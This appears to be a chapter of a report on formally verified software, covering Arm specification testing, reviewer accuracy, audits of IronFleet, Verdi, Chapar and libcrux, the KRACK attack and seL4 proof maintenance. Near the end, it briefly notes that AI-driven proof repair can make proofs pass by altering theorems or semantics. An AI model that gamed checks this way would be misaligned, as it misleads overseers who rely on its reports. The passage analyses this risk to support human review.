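Alastair Reid and colleagues at Arm, which designs processors for phones and other devices, applied several of these checks to a very large specification. Arm's manuals define what programs can expect from a processor, so a mistake in them can undermine proofs about compilers and kernels. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to turn the manuals for two processor families into specifications that a computer can run. The v8-A family runs applications under an operating system, and v8-M is for microcontrollers, the small processors inside other equipment. The manuals had over 6,000 pages and included more than 50,000 lines of pseudocode, a code-like notation meant for human readers.

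The first step was to make the pseudocode precise. Reid worked out consistent rules for the notation with Arm's architects, who decide how the processors should behave, and built tools to check and run the pseudocode. Correcting errors of syntax and type changed about 12 per cent of the lines. These errors caused problems for the tools, but few would have misled a human reader. The gaps were more serious. Some places had only a comment where there should have been code, and the basic cycle of fetching an instruction, carrying it out and moving to the next was described only in English, scattered across the manual. Making the specification run took another 8,190 lines.

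Reid then ran the programs Arm uses to test its processors on the specifications. More than 11,000 of these programs, which together execute over 2.5 billion instructions, were for 64-bit v8-A processors, and more than 3,500 were for v8-M. By 2016, the specifications passed every test of individual instructions. The v8-M specification also passed every test of system features such as memory protection, while v8-A passed between 98 and 100 per cent, depending on the feature. These figures leave out tests of debugging and of several processors working together, which make up almost half of the total.

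Reid describes several errors that testing exposed, but doesn't give a total. In one case, the English text contradicted the pseudocode. A test originally followed the pseudocode, but somebody changed it to match Arm's simulator, which followed the English. The architects said that the pseudocode was right, so Arm corrected the text, the test and the simulator, even though all three had agreed.

The tests had other faults too. Many of the microcontroller tests depended on behaviour that the manual does not specify. The tests of one floating-point operation covered a result of +0.0 but not −0.0, so one branch of the specification never ran.

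Other comparisons found different errors:

- Random sequences of instructions, run on both the specification and a simulator, exposed a mistake in an instruction that reports who may access a memory location.
- An analysis of how information flows through v8-M's new security features found places where the specification did not express what the architects intended. It also found possible attacks that the architects had not considered.
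- A comparison with the designs of five processors under development found no errors in the published specification. It did reveal that Reid's team had misunderstood one of its rules.

Tests are good at checking what a processor should do but poor at checking what it must never do. *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* (Reid, 2017) therefore sets out to prove general properties of the specification, many of them taken from the manual's English text. One property concerns lockup, a state in which the processor stops after an error it can't handle. The manual lists the only ways to leave this state, such as a reset. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looked for a case in which the processor leaves lockup in some other way. If no such case exists, the property holds.

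Reid wrote 38 invariants and 23 other properties. The tools converted the 15,000-line specification into a formula of about 500,000 lines, or 750,000 with optional security features on. With those features off, the solver proved 57 of the 61 statements, one failed, and three took too long to decide. With the features on, the solver proved 52 statements, two failed, and seven took too long. Some of the undecided statements were invariants that the other proofs depend on, so Reid did not claim a guarantee.

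Even so, the work found 12 errors in a specification that had already been thoroughly tested. Two affected security. In a version of the processor that should treat every memory access as non-secure, one case treated an access as secure. Some of the others were ordinary mistakes, such as a check placed after the action it was meant to guard. The proofs also exposed nine problems in the English text, including a rule about entering lockup that had been true of the previous version of the architecture but no longer was.

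As with seL4, a failed proof did not show which of the two descriptions was wrong. The architects could tell because the solver gave them a specific case, and they knew what the processor should do in it. They did not have to read a 500,000-line formula.

### How well people read formal specifications

Expert reviewers can catch errors that no automatic check would find, such as a requirement that everyone else forgot. But they have to understand what the formal text permits, and researchers have rarely tested whether they do. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers that claimed interpretability, or something similar, for specifications in temporal logic, which describes how things change over time. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

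Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to judge specifications for a robot team playing capture the flag. A specification might require the robots to stay away from an opponent throughout some period and to reach the flag at some point during it. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. They did well on the valid specifications but usually failed to notice when a specification permitted a losing plan. Presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. The 13 participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, though they also tended to be overconfident. Because there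 were so few of them, the study is weaker evidence about experts than about the public.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias among 86 Python programmers. Each participant saw short functions with postconditions written by language models. They recognised 74 per cent of the correct postconditions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. One function was meant to return the elements that two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the faulty postcondition rejected it. Only 10 per cent of those who saw this postcondition noticed that it was wrong, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

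Suppose one specification in ten is faulty, and reviewers are as accurate as these programmers. They would approve 74 per cent of the correct specifications and 51 per cent of the faulty ones. About 7 per cent of the approved specifications would still be faulty, so the review would have removed little of the risk.

The incorrect postconditions in this study rejected right answers, an error that a failed proof would often expose anyway. For safety, it matters more whether people notice that a specification is too weak. Participants also rated how completely each postcondition described its function. For the correct postconditions, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the number of faulty programs the postcondition could detect.

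Plain-English explanations did not help overall. When an explanation left out one of the postcondition's requirements, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. Programming experience made no detectable difference.

People may be better at judging examples than formal specifications. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that finds inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree, so that the user can judge whether a particular output is right. For example, the user might decide whether the shared elements of the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should be 2, 2. Answering no establishes that the result should not contain repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and did not ask people to read formal specifications,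 but the architects at Arm also worked from specific cases.

ARIA is funding tools for both parts of this work. Ammann wants elicitation tools to help people state their goals and assumptions, including knowledge they have never put into words or that is spread across several people. Auditing tools should reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other tools would let people move between informal descriptions, diagrams and formal text. These are aims rather than results. The evidence supports the emphasis on counterexamples but gives less reason to expect much from diagrams, since decision trees didn't help participants in the capture-the-flag study. Elicitation matters most when nobody knows the right answer yet. For example, the owners of a power grid might discover which baseline they want only after seeing a plan that a draft specification would permit.

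### AI systems as reviewers

If people are poor at finding faults in specifications, AI systems could do it for them. The agents that audited the CLEVER benchmark found many. Language models can also notice problems that tests miss. Tests on small inputs don't show whether a program is too slow or never stops, so Wang and colleagues also used language models to judge the programs generated for the AUXSPEC data. These judges rejected 19.6 per cent of the programs that had passed every test. But they missed errors too, as the expert review of AUXSPEC's evaluation problems showed.

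One could instead have two AI systems write the specification separately and compare the results. Wherever the versions differ, at least one of them is wrong or the requirement is ambiguous. This doubles the writing, and somebody has to settle the differences. Comparing them also can't reveal a mistake that both versions share.

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, used eligibility rules for clinical trials to test how often two versions agree. One model wrote a formal condition for eligibility, another wrote a program to decide it, and Dafny checked whether the two always gave the same answer. Both models first received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt. When each had to read the original text instead, agreement fell to 59.3 per cent, even though the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, filled both roles. The earlier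 agreement had come largely from the shared list, and any mistake in that list would have appeared in both versions.

Stronger models did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini agreed on 34.4 per cent of the documents and directly contradicted each other on 42.7 per cent. Some of this disagreement may come from the instructions, which told one model to keep to the literal wording and the other to infer what the doctors meant. In another pairing, one model's program called the condition that the other model had written. Dafny accepted this, although the program did not provide a second reading of the text.

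Maji did not have correct answers to compare with, so the study doesn't show how often two models agree on a mistake. That rate depends on whether the models' errors are independent. If two models each misread 10 per cent of requirements and their errors are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both wrong 1 per cent. Even if they always made the same mistake when both were wrong, only 1 in 82 agreed versions, or about 1.2 per cent, would be faulty.

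Now suppose that 8 per cent of requirements mislead both models in the same way, and that the models' other errors are independent. Each model still misreads 10 per cent of requirements overall, and about 8.3 per cent of the versions they agree on are faulty, so agreement makes an error only slightly less likely.

The second assumption is probably closer to the truth for similar models, which learn from much of the same text. Codex and Gemini, which come from different companies, left out the same guarantee on the contest problem about rectangles that share a common point. Using different kinds of evidence should help more than adding another model. Even so, Arm's tests, simulators and processors sometimes shared an error, although they came from different teams.

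An AI reviewer is most useful when it produces a case that people can check. For example, when reviewing a specification for a power grid, it might find a plan that keeps hospital admissions low by cutting off remote villages. A verifier can confirm that the specification permits the plan, and residents can say they don't want it, so nobody has to trust the reviewer. If the reviewer reports no problems, however, people have to trust that it searched well and would have recognised a harmful plan. That trust is hard to justify if the reviewer is as untrusted as the AI system the specification is meant to constrain.

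## Auditing verified software for what its proof left out

Even a specification that means exactly what its author intended protects only the code proved against it. Every finished program also depends on other code, such as the functions that read files and send messages. The verification boundary separates code covered by machine-checked proof from code trusted without it. Users of a "verified" program often don't know where that boundary is, so an auditor starts by identifying it.

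The auditor follows the program from input to output and checks whether each part has a proof that a proof checker has accepted. If a part has none, the auditor writes down what the proof of the verified code assumes about it and tries to make that assumption fail. For example, the proof for code that keeps a log on disk may assume that the operating system writes each entry completely or not at all. The auditor can stop the machine halfway through a write and see whether the program still starts.

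### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) audited three research prototypes of distributed systems in this way in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers, so that clients can carry on when one server crashes. The servers keep the copies consistent by following a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. Programmers often make mistakes when they implement these protocols, which makes them a natural target for proof.

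Two of the prototypes, IronFleet and Verdi, aimed to prove linearizability, which means that clients see the same results as if a single server carried out their requests one at a time. The third, Chapar, aimed to prove causal consistency, a weaker property under which anyone who sees the effect of an event can also see its cause.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the audit and found 16 bugs. They read the code and specifications, and built a tool that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned false errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

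| | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system. None of the bugs was in the protocols, although the researchers specifically looked for bugs there.

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang. Verdi's developers had assumed that disk writes are all or nothing, so a server that crashed during a write crashed again every time it tried to restart. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it deleted the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash between the two steps lost the data.

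One of Chapar's bugs broke the very property that its developers had proved:

1. Client A stores the value "NA" and then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" in a second place.
3. The network delivers A's first message again, and a server puts "NA" back.
4. Client C reads "Reply" in the second place but "NA" in the first.

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer sent messages by UDP, which can lose or repeat them. A client can then see a reply but not the request that caused it.

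Another crash came from a function generated from verified code. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, the function ran out of memory while listing what the server had missed. The proof covered the function's output but not its memory use.

### A specification that allowed requests to run twice

IronFleet's specification bug involves a counter that the developers supplied as an example application. Suppose the counter stands at 5 and a client asks the servers to add 1. They do so, but the network loses their reply. The client can't tell a lost reply from a crashed server, so it sends the request again. The servers should recognise the repeated request and leave the counter at 6. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification would also have accepted servers that carried out the request twice and left the counter at 7.

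Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out duplicates. The verifier still accepted it. They then combined IronFleet's specification with the counter's and proved that together they allowed a single operation to take the counter to any value.

The developers replied that they already knew this. They said that linearizability, as they understood it, did not require carrying out each request exactly once, and that an application could filter duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code clarifying this. Nothing had gone wrong for users of the existing program. But a later developer could have accidentally broken the program's duplicate filter, and the verifier would have reported no error. Any application that relied on the filter would then have returned wrong results.

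The researchers also automated the experiment with a form of mutation testing. Their tool disabled random pieces of a chosen function until it found an altered program that still passed verification. This took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function. A developer has to choose which functions to try, since searching the whole program at random could take a lot of computing time.

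Chapar's specification bug was in an example client that checks whether a photo is available once a post announces it. The client tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so the check always succeeded.

### A verifier that approved everything

IronFleet's package contained a 64-bit version of Z3, the program that searches for its proofs, but libraries for 32-bit machines, so Z3 crashed whenever it started. This should have made every verification fail, but the tool that managed the process also had a bug. It read the line of output that counted errors and stopped before the next line, which reported the crash. As a result, it approved every program, including one that asserted something false. It also built the program as usual, in about the usual time, so a developer had little reason to be suspicious.

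A third bug made the verifier report success when a user interrupted it. All three were in the software around the verifier's core, which Fonseca and colleagues did not set out to examine. An auditor can detect such faults by checking that the verifier rejects a false statement. The researchers combined such checks with their tests of the shim layer and the specifications in a toolkit that found 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

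MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the audit, lists similar gaps in other projects. For example, the specification of FSCQ, a verified file system, did not match what some users expected of a command that forces data onto the disk.

### The libcrux dispute

In 2026, an audit of two related cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, led to a public argument about what "verified" means. libcrux is written in the programming language Rust, and its developers at the company Cryspen verify parts of it with the proof system F*. hpke-rs encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company moved its cryptographic engineering into a new firm, CE Labs, so some accounts name CE Labs as the developer.

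*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine had caused real decryption failures in the messaging protocol Signal.

A bug in unverified code can undermine the verified code around it. In libcrux's version of ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, the build files list 27 modules for verification, mostly arithmetic and encoding. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026), published by Kobeissi's company, points out that the list omitted the top-level code that decides whether a signature is valid. That code checked that a number in the signature was within a limit. For one version of the standard, the limit should have been 130,994, but the code used 262,066. The number can't exceed 131,072, so the check never rejected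 anything.

### A wrong constant in the specification

The four findings about specifications and proofs are more relevant here. One concerns ML-KEM, a standard that lets two computers agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer should be unable to work out. ML-KEM represents data as numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, it compresses each number to a d-bit number y, and later expands y by multiplying it by 3,329 / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number.

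Programmers often round a division by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the remainder. To expand a number, the formula is therefore

(3,329 · y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

where the division drops the remainder. Compression divides by 3,329, so there the right number to add is 1,664. libcrux's specification added 1,664 in both places. For d = 4 and y = 1, the standard gives (3,329 + 8) / 16 = 208, while the specification gives (3,329 + 1,664) / 16 = 312. For y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 104.

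Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* says that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for all five bit sizes that ML-KEM uses. That is correct for 1, 4, 5 and 10 bits, but with 11 bits the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0. The specification is still wrong, but a test on one of those inputs would not have exposed the error.

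The Rust code used the right formula, so running the proof should have exposed the mistake. But the build system was set to accept the proof for the relevant module without checking it, and the project's status page still listed the module as fully verified.

Another specification left out a conversion between two ways of representing a polynomial, although the Rust code and its English comment both included it. A third error was a lemma stating that numbers of up to 12 bits fit into a single bit. The developers' build skipped slow proofs by default, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automated process in the repository that ever turned the check on. The status page listed the proof as complete, but a comment at the top of the file described it as incomplete.

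The last of the four was in the specification of multiplication for certain Intel processor instructions. The specification defined the product of x and y as x times x, which gives 9 for 3 and 4. The file also contained unproved axioms about how multiplication should behave. Under one of them, multiplying by a power of two has the same effect as shifting the bits to the left, which gives 12 for 3 and 4. The definition and the axioms contradict each other, and one can prove anything from a contradiction.

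Symbolic Software concludes that the verifier would accept incorrect code. That seems too strong for proofs that use only the axioms, because the developers had hidden the definition from the solver and the axioms describe what the processor does. Still, nobody had proved the axioms, and a proof that also used the hidden definition could have proved something false.

### What the developers said

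Symbolic Software published its first findings on 5 February in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026). It objected to marketing that described libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". On 12 February, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Bhargavan acknowledged bugs in unverified code, including one of his own, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far.

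One of the acknowledged bugs was in a fallback for Arm processors that lack a particular instruction. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), the bug produced wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Bhargavan had tested the library only on newer machines, which never ran the fallback.

Bhargavan's statement about verified code came before the four findings about specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software published three of the findings in the five days after the statement and the fourth on 19 February, and it presents them as a refutation. But the Rust code that users run was correct in all four cases, so "vulnerabilities" is a strong word for them, and Bhargavan's statement holds if it concerns faults in running code. For at least three of the four, however, the checker had never checked the relevant proofs, so the code had not been verified, even if the status page listed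 it as verified.

The developers fixed the faults in running code. They corrected the two ML-DSA bugs in early March and credited their discoverer. In an advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26*, they credit Kobeissi with first reporting two others. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories," referring to how the company announced the faults. None of the later post titles on Cryspen's blog suggests an answer to the findings about specifications.

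Bhargavan also said that Cryspen had begun rewriting its documentation to be more precise. The company now claims that verification removes bugs from "large sections" of the *libcrux* library's codebase, which is easier to defend than a claim about the whole library.

Kobeissi sorts failures at the verification boundary into five types and compares libcrux with Amazon Web Services' verified cryptographic library. The same types of failure occurred in both, but the projects differed in how they documented the boundary, whether they ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered.

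### Wi-Fi and the property nobody proved

One of the nine faults in unverified code was a counter in hpke-rs that could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library used this counter to produce nonces, numbers that must never repeat under the same key because a repeat can let an attacker read or forge messages. Wi-Fi had the same problem in 2017, even though researchers had correctly proved security properties of its protocol.

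When a device joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. In 2005, researchers proved on paper that an attacker can't learn this key and that both sides end up agreeing on it. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack called KRACK. It works like this:

1. The access point sends the third message. The device installs the key, sets its nonce counter to the start and replies with the fourth message.
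2. The attacker blocks the reply, and the device begins to send encrypted data.
3. The access point assumes that its message got lost, so it sends the third message again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter, so it encrypts new data with nonces it has already used.

WPA2 encrypts data by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the nonce. Write p₁ and p₂ for two packets, k for the stream, and ⊕ for the operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If a device uses the same stream twice, the attacker can combine the encrypted packets:

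(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

The stream cancels out. An attacker who can guess the first packet, for example because it is a standard request, can then compute the second without learning the key.

The proof did not describe when or how often a device installs its key. The missing requirement was that no device ever encrypts two different packets with the same key and nonce. An auditor who only checked the steps of the proof would have found nothing wrong. To find this gap, an auditor has to start from what users want, which is that nobody else can read their data, and ask whether the proved properties ensure it.

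### Defects with and without proofs

Verified software has bugs, but it should be compared with unverified software. Fonseca and colleagues collected a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra, which many companies use. After leaving out minor problems, they had 555 confirmed bugs. Twelve of these were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers had found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes, which is good evidence that the proofs worked.

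The same figures show how little of a complete system those proofs would have covered. Only about 2 per cent of the bugs were in protocols, while 230 bugs were in data storage on single servers and 160 were in management tools. Even in the components that Verdi also had (protocols, communication, recovery and logging), 12 of the 58 bugs were in protocols. The researchers warn against comparing the unverified systems' total with the 16 bugs in the prototypes, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users.

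Cryptographic software has a longer record. HACL\*, an older verified library that Bhargavan helped develop, supplies code to Firefox and Linux. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source, and the library also contains 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, they twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and the proofs, which suggests that the code had contained the same errors despite the proofs. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C, although it makes up only about 1 per cent of the library.

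Steinbach and colleagues quote an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines of delivered software. At that rate, 135,000 lines would contain between 135 and 3,375 errors. The comparison is rough because generated code differs from handwritten code, Bhargavan gives no count for the unverified part, and the specifications may contain more errors than the two already known. But the gap is wide enough that proof probably accounts for much of it.

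Recent searches with AI systems are consistent with this. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports seven confirmed bugs that AI agents found in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptographic library. One was a loss of arithmetic precision, a kind of error that a proof of functional correctness is meant to exclude. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a similar search of a verified data compression program. It found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, but the fault was in the software that runs Lean programs. The compression program itself had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026).

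Together with the CompCert results, this evidence suggests that proofs remove most of the errors they target. An auditor with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the specification and the boundary, and little on looking for ordinary bugs in code that a checker has really accepted.

### A checklist for "verified" software

A reader who meets a claim that some program is verified can ask the following questions.

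- Which parts of the program that people run does the proof cover? The build files are a better guide than the website. If the code that makes the final decision is unverified, proofs about the arithmetic beneath it may not help.
- What property did somebody prove, and would it rule out the failure that matters most? It helps to describe that failure before reading the theorem.
- Does the checker really check every proof? Search for proofs that the build accepts unchecked and for axioms without proofs, then try a false statement. In July 2026, a bug in the core of Lean let through an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, so it also matters which version of the checker accepted the proof.
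- What has anyone compared the specification with? For a published standard, known inputs and outputs are a cheap test. Expanding 0 would have exposed libcrux's wrong constant at four of the five sizes.
- Does the proof concern the program itself or a translation of it? Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, built insecure programs that passed their tests and still went through the tool that translates Rust into F\* without a warning.
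- What does the proof assume about networks, disks, memory and the processor, and has anyone tried to break those assumptions?

The answers can be good even when the trusted part is large. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of Signal's own code. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. They are about 6.5 million lines long and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Those trusted lines amount to 0.4 per cent of the proof's length, but they are more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification.

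The team also tried the method on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. According to Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), it found the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is a strong test because the flaws were real programmers' mistakes, but it can't show whether the specification would exclude a kind of attack that nobody has discovered. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover only a small program built around Signal's code for one-to-one conversations and leave out the rest of the library.

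Verified Garbage (2026) presents a new cryptographic library. Language models wrote its code, proofs and specifications, and people then reviewed the specifications. Its developers state that its correctness depends on the specifications for the algorithms and the processors. This tells auditors what to check, but the studies of human reviewers give little reason to rely on reading alone. Auditors can check much of each algorithm's specification against official test values. The specifications for the six processor families would need testing like Reid's at Arm.

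## Keeping specification, proof and deployed system in step

A proof covers one version of the code, in one configuration, under stated assumptions. Afterwards, programmers revise the code, customers run it on other hardware, and the environment stops matching the model used in the proof. Much of the evidence on what it takes to keep a proof up to date comes from the seL4 developers, who have maintained theirs since 2009.

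### What it costs to change verified code

Klein and colleagues recorded how much proof work different changes to the kernel caused.

| Change | Proof work |
|---|---|
| A simple new kernel call | Less than one person-week |
| A large feature that affects many parts of the kernel | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A new kind of capability, less than 5 per cent of the code | About one person-year |

The last change added reply capabilities, which disappear after letting a program answer one message. It involved little code, but many of the facts about capabilities that the proof relied on were no longer true.

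Because of invariants, the number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much proof work a change needs. Suppose the scheduler keeps its queue as a list in which each entry points to both of its neighbours. One invariant is that these pointers agree. Code anywhere in the kernel could break it by writing to the wrong pointer, so the team has to prove that none does. With f functions and i invariants, there are roughly f × i facts to prove, so another function adds i facts and another invariant adds f. Heiser's rule is that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which means a specification 15 per cent larger takes about 32 per cent more effort in total.

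The largest new feature since the first proof added about 15 per cent to the code. It gives each task a budget of processor time, so that urgent and less urgent tasks can share a processor. A network driver might get 2 microseconds in every 10. McInerney (2024), in *seL4® verification*, describes one difficulty in verifying this feature. The kernel stores a budget as a list of portions that become available at different times. The first portion must be at least twice the kernel's longest possible running time. If it is too small, the kernel merges the next portion into it and checks again. To prove that this loop ends, the team had to show that every budget is large enough in total, which became a new invariant for the whole system.

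According to the seL4 Foundation, the team has proved functional correctness for this feature on RISC-V processors after years of work and will adapt the proof to 64-bit Arm. The work also uncovered some of the defects that version 16.0.0 fixed.

The effort that proofs require also affects what developers are willing to tidy up. One constant in the seL4 kernel marks the upper limit of the memory available to programs. On some platforms it is the last usable address, and on others the first unusable one. Making it consistent would have broken existing programs and required changes to the proofs, so the seL4 Foundation added a second constant and advised developers to stop using the first.

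The seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet* gives the rule "No code change without proof validation." The proof checker runs automatically, so developers can rerun all the proofs after each change. The libcrux build, by contrast, skipped some of its proofs. seL4's proofs have grown from about 200,000 lines to 1.3 million as the team has added properties, features and types of processor. Rerunning them takes only computer time, but somebody has to repair each proof that fails.

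### Whether AI systems have made maintenance cheaper

Language models have made new proofs much faster to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A comparable proof had taken the same researcher several months by hand. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of the proof system F\*, reports that since late 2025 agents have been able to produce hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

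The results on seL4's own theorems are older and more modest. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model that proved 51.67 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems. People had already proved them all, and the model received the relevant definitions and lemmas. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to prove a sample theorem about capabilities. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the proofs about Signal's code suggest that they could do far better.

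When a proof fails after a code change, the proof may need adjusting, the new code may have a bug, or the specification may be out of date. Adjusting the proof is often trivial. If a programmer moves part of a function into a separate helper function, the program behaves as before, but the old proof may not use the helper's definition. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) found that adding one name to one line repaired 109 of 139 such failures.

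Other changes invalidate the old argument. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) concerns a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory no longer in use. The collector's proof relied on older objects never pointing to newer ones. That stopped being true when the language allowed programs to modify existing objects. OpenAI's Codex repaired the proof under a person's supervision.

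*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) tested maintenance more directly. AI agents wrote twelve updates to six small Python components, and GPT-6 Astra had three attempts at each proof. It succeeded in 14 of 24 trials when it could see the old proof, and in 10 of 24 when it could not. The difference came entirely from one component, whose old proof showed how to use a certain library. When the model received that information in both conditions, the difference disappeared.

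AI systems have clearly reduced the effort of writing proofs, and probably of repairing them. But these experiments don't show how much work a change like reply capabilities would now take. In May 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* still described verification as more time-intensive than software development.

Easier repair also carries the risk that a proof succeeds because the theorem has changed. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that fixes defects in a compiler and then updates the correctness proofs. Some of its fixes change the formal semantics, which is part of the specification. The report on the garbage collector points out that theorem statements and definitions are much shorter than proofs. People can therefore review every change to a theorem, definition or axiom themselves and let an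 AI system edit the proofs freely, since the checker will catch mistakes in them.

### Working out which specifications a change affects

To review a change, people first need to know what it did to the program's behaviour. Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *Specification Inference for Evolving Systems*, built a tool for this called DeltaSpec. It generates tests for the old and new versions of a Java program and uses a tool based on Daikon to infer a set of rules for each. If S₁ contains the rules that hold for the old version and S₂ those that hold for the new one, then

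removed rules = S₁ − S₂, and added rules = S₂ − S₁,

where the minus sign means "leaving out the members of".

One of their examples is a function that should return the largest absolute value in a list. The programmer changed `+=` to `=` in `max += Math.max(max, Math.abs(a))`. For the list −4, 0, 3, 1, −6, 3, the old code returns 128 and the new code returns 6. The change removes the rule that the result is at least the sum of the absolute values, here 17, and adds the rule that the result equals the largest absolute value. A reviewer can judge these two rules more easily than a single test that expects 6.

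If a change removes a rule that also appears in the formal specification, either the specification needs updating or the change was a mistake. Degiovanni and colleagues wrote 56 rules by hand for 18 real changes, and DeltaSpec recovered 88 per cent of those it could express. On another 39 changes, its rules detected an average of 78.3 per cent of the artificial faults related to the change. Like Daikon, DeltaSpec depends on tests, so it can miss a change that affects only rare inputs.

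*From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which developers request changes through the specification, a structured plain-language description of the code base. The system checks the description by rebuilding the code from it alone. When the system changes the code, it also updates the description. This keeps the two consistent, but a mistaken request would introduce the error into both.

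### The configuration that users run

A user may also run a different version from the one engineers verified. seL4 has more than 120 configuration options, and its proofs used to depend on constants such as the memory addresses of a particular board's devices. Even a simple change of board required a proof expert. According to Klein's abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), the proofs held for only 5 of 29 platforms when a project to improve this began.

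McInerney counted 18 verified configurations out of 32 in 2024, or 56 per cent. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* listed a proof configuration for 29 of 38 hardware platforms, or 76 per cent. The 29 included all 27 Arm boards but only one of nine RISC-V platforms. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because one platform can have several configurations and some proofs cover more properties than others. Much of the progress came from rewriting the proofs to hold for a range of constants, and one new platform needed no work from proof engineers.

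The proofs do not necessarily cover every way of using a listed board. The Raspberry Pi 4, for example, has a proof configuration and four processor cores, but seL4's proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single core. On 64-bit Intel processors, the proofs cover functional correctness but not confidentiality or integrity, and they leave out the optimised route for short messages.

Default settings can cause the same problem. Until version 16.0.0, one option for some 32-bit Arm processors had different defaults in verification builds and release builds. A developer who accepted the release default therefore got a kernel that differed from the verified one.

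### Testing Raft implementations against their specification

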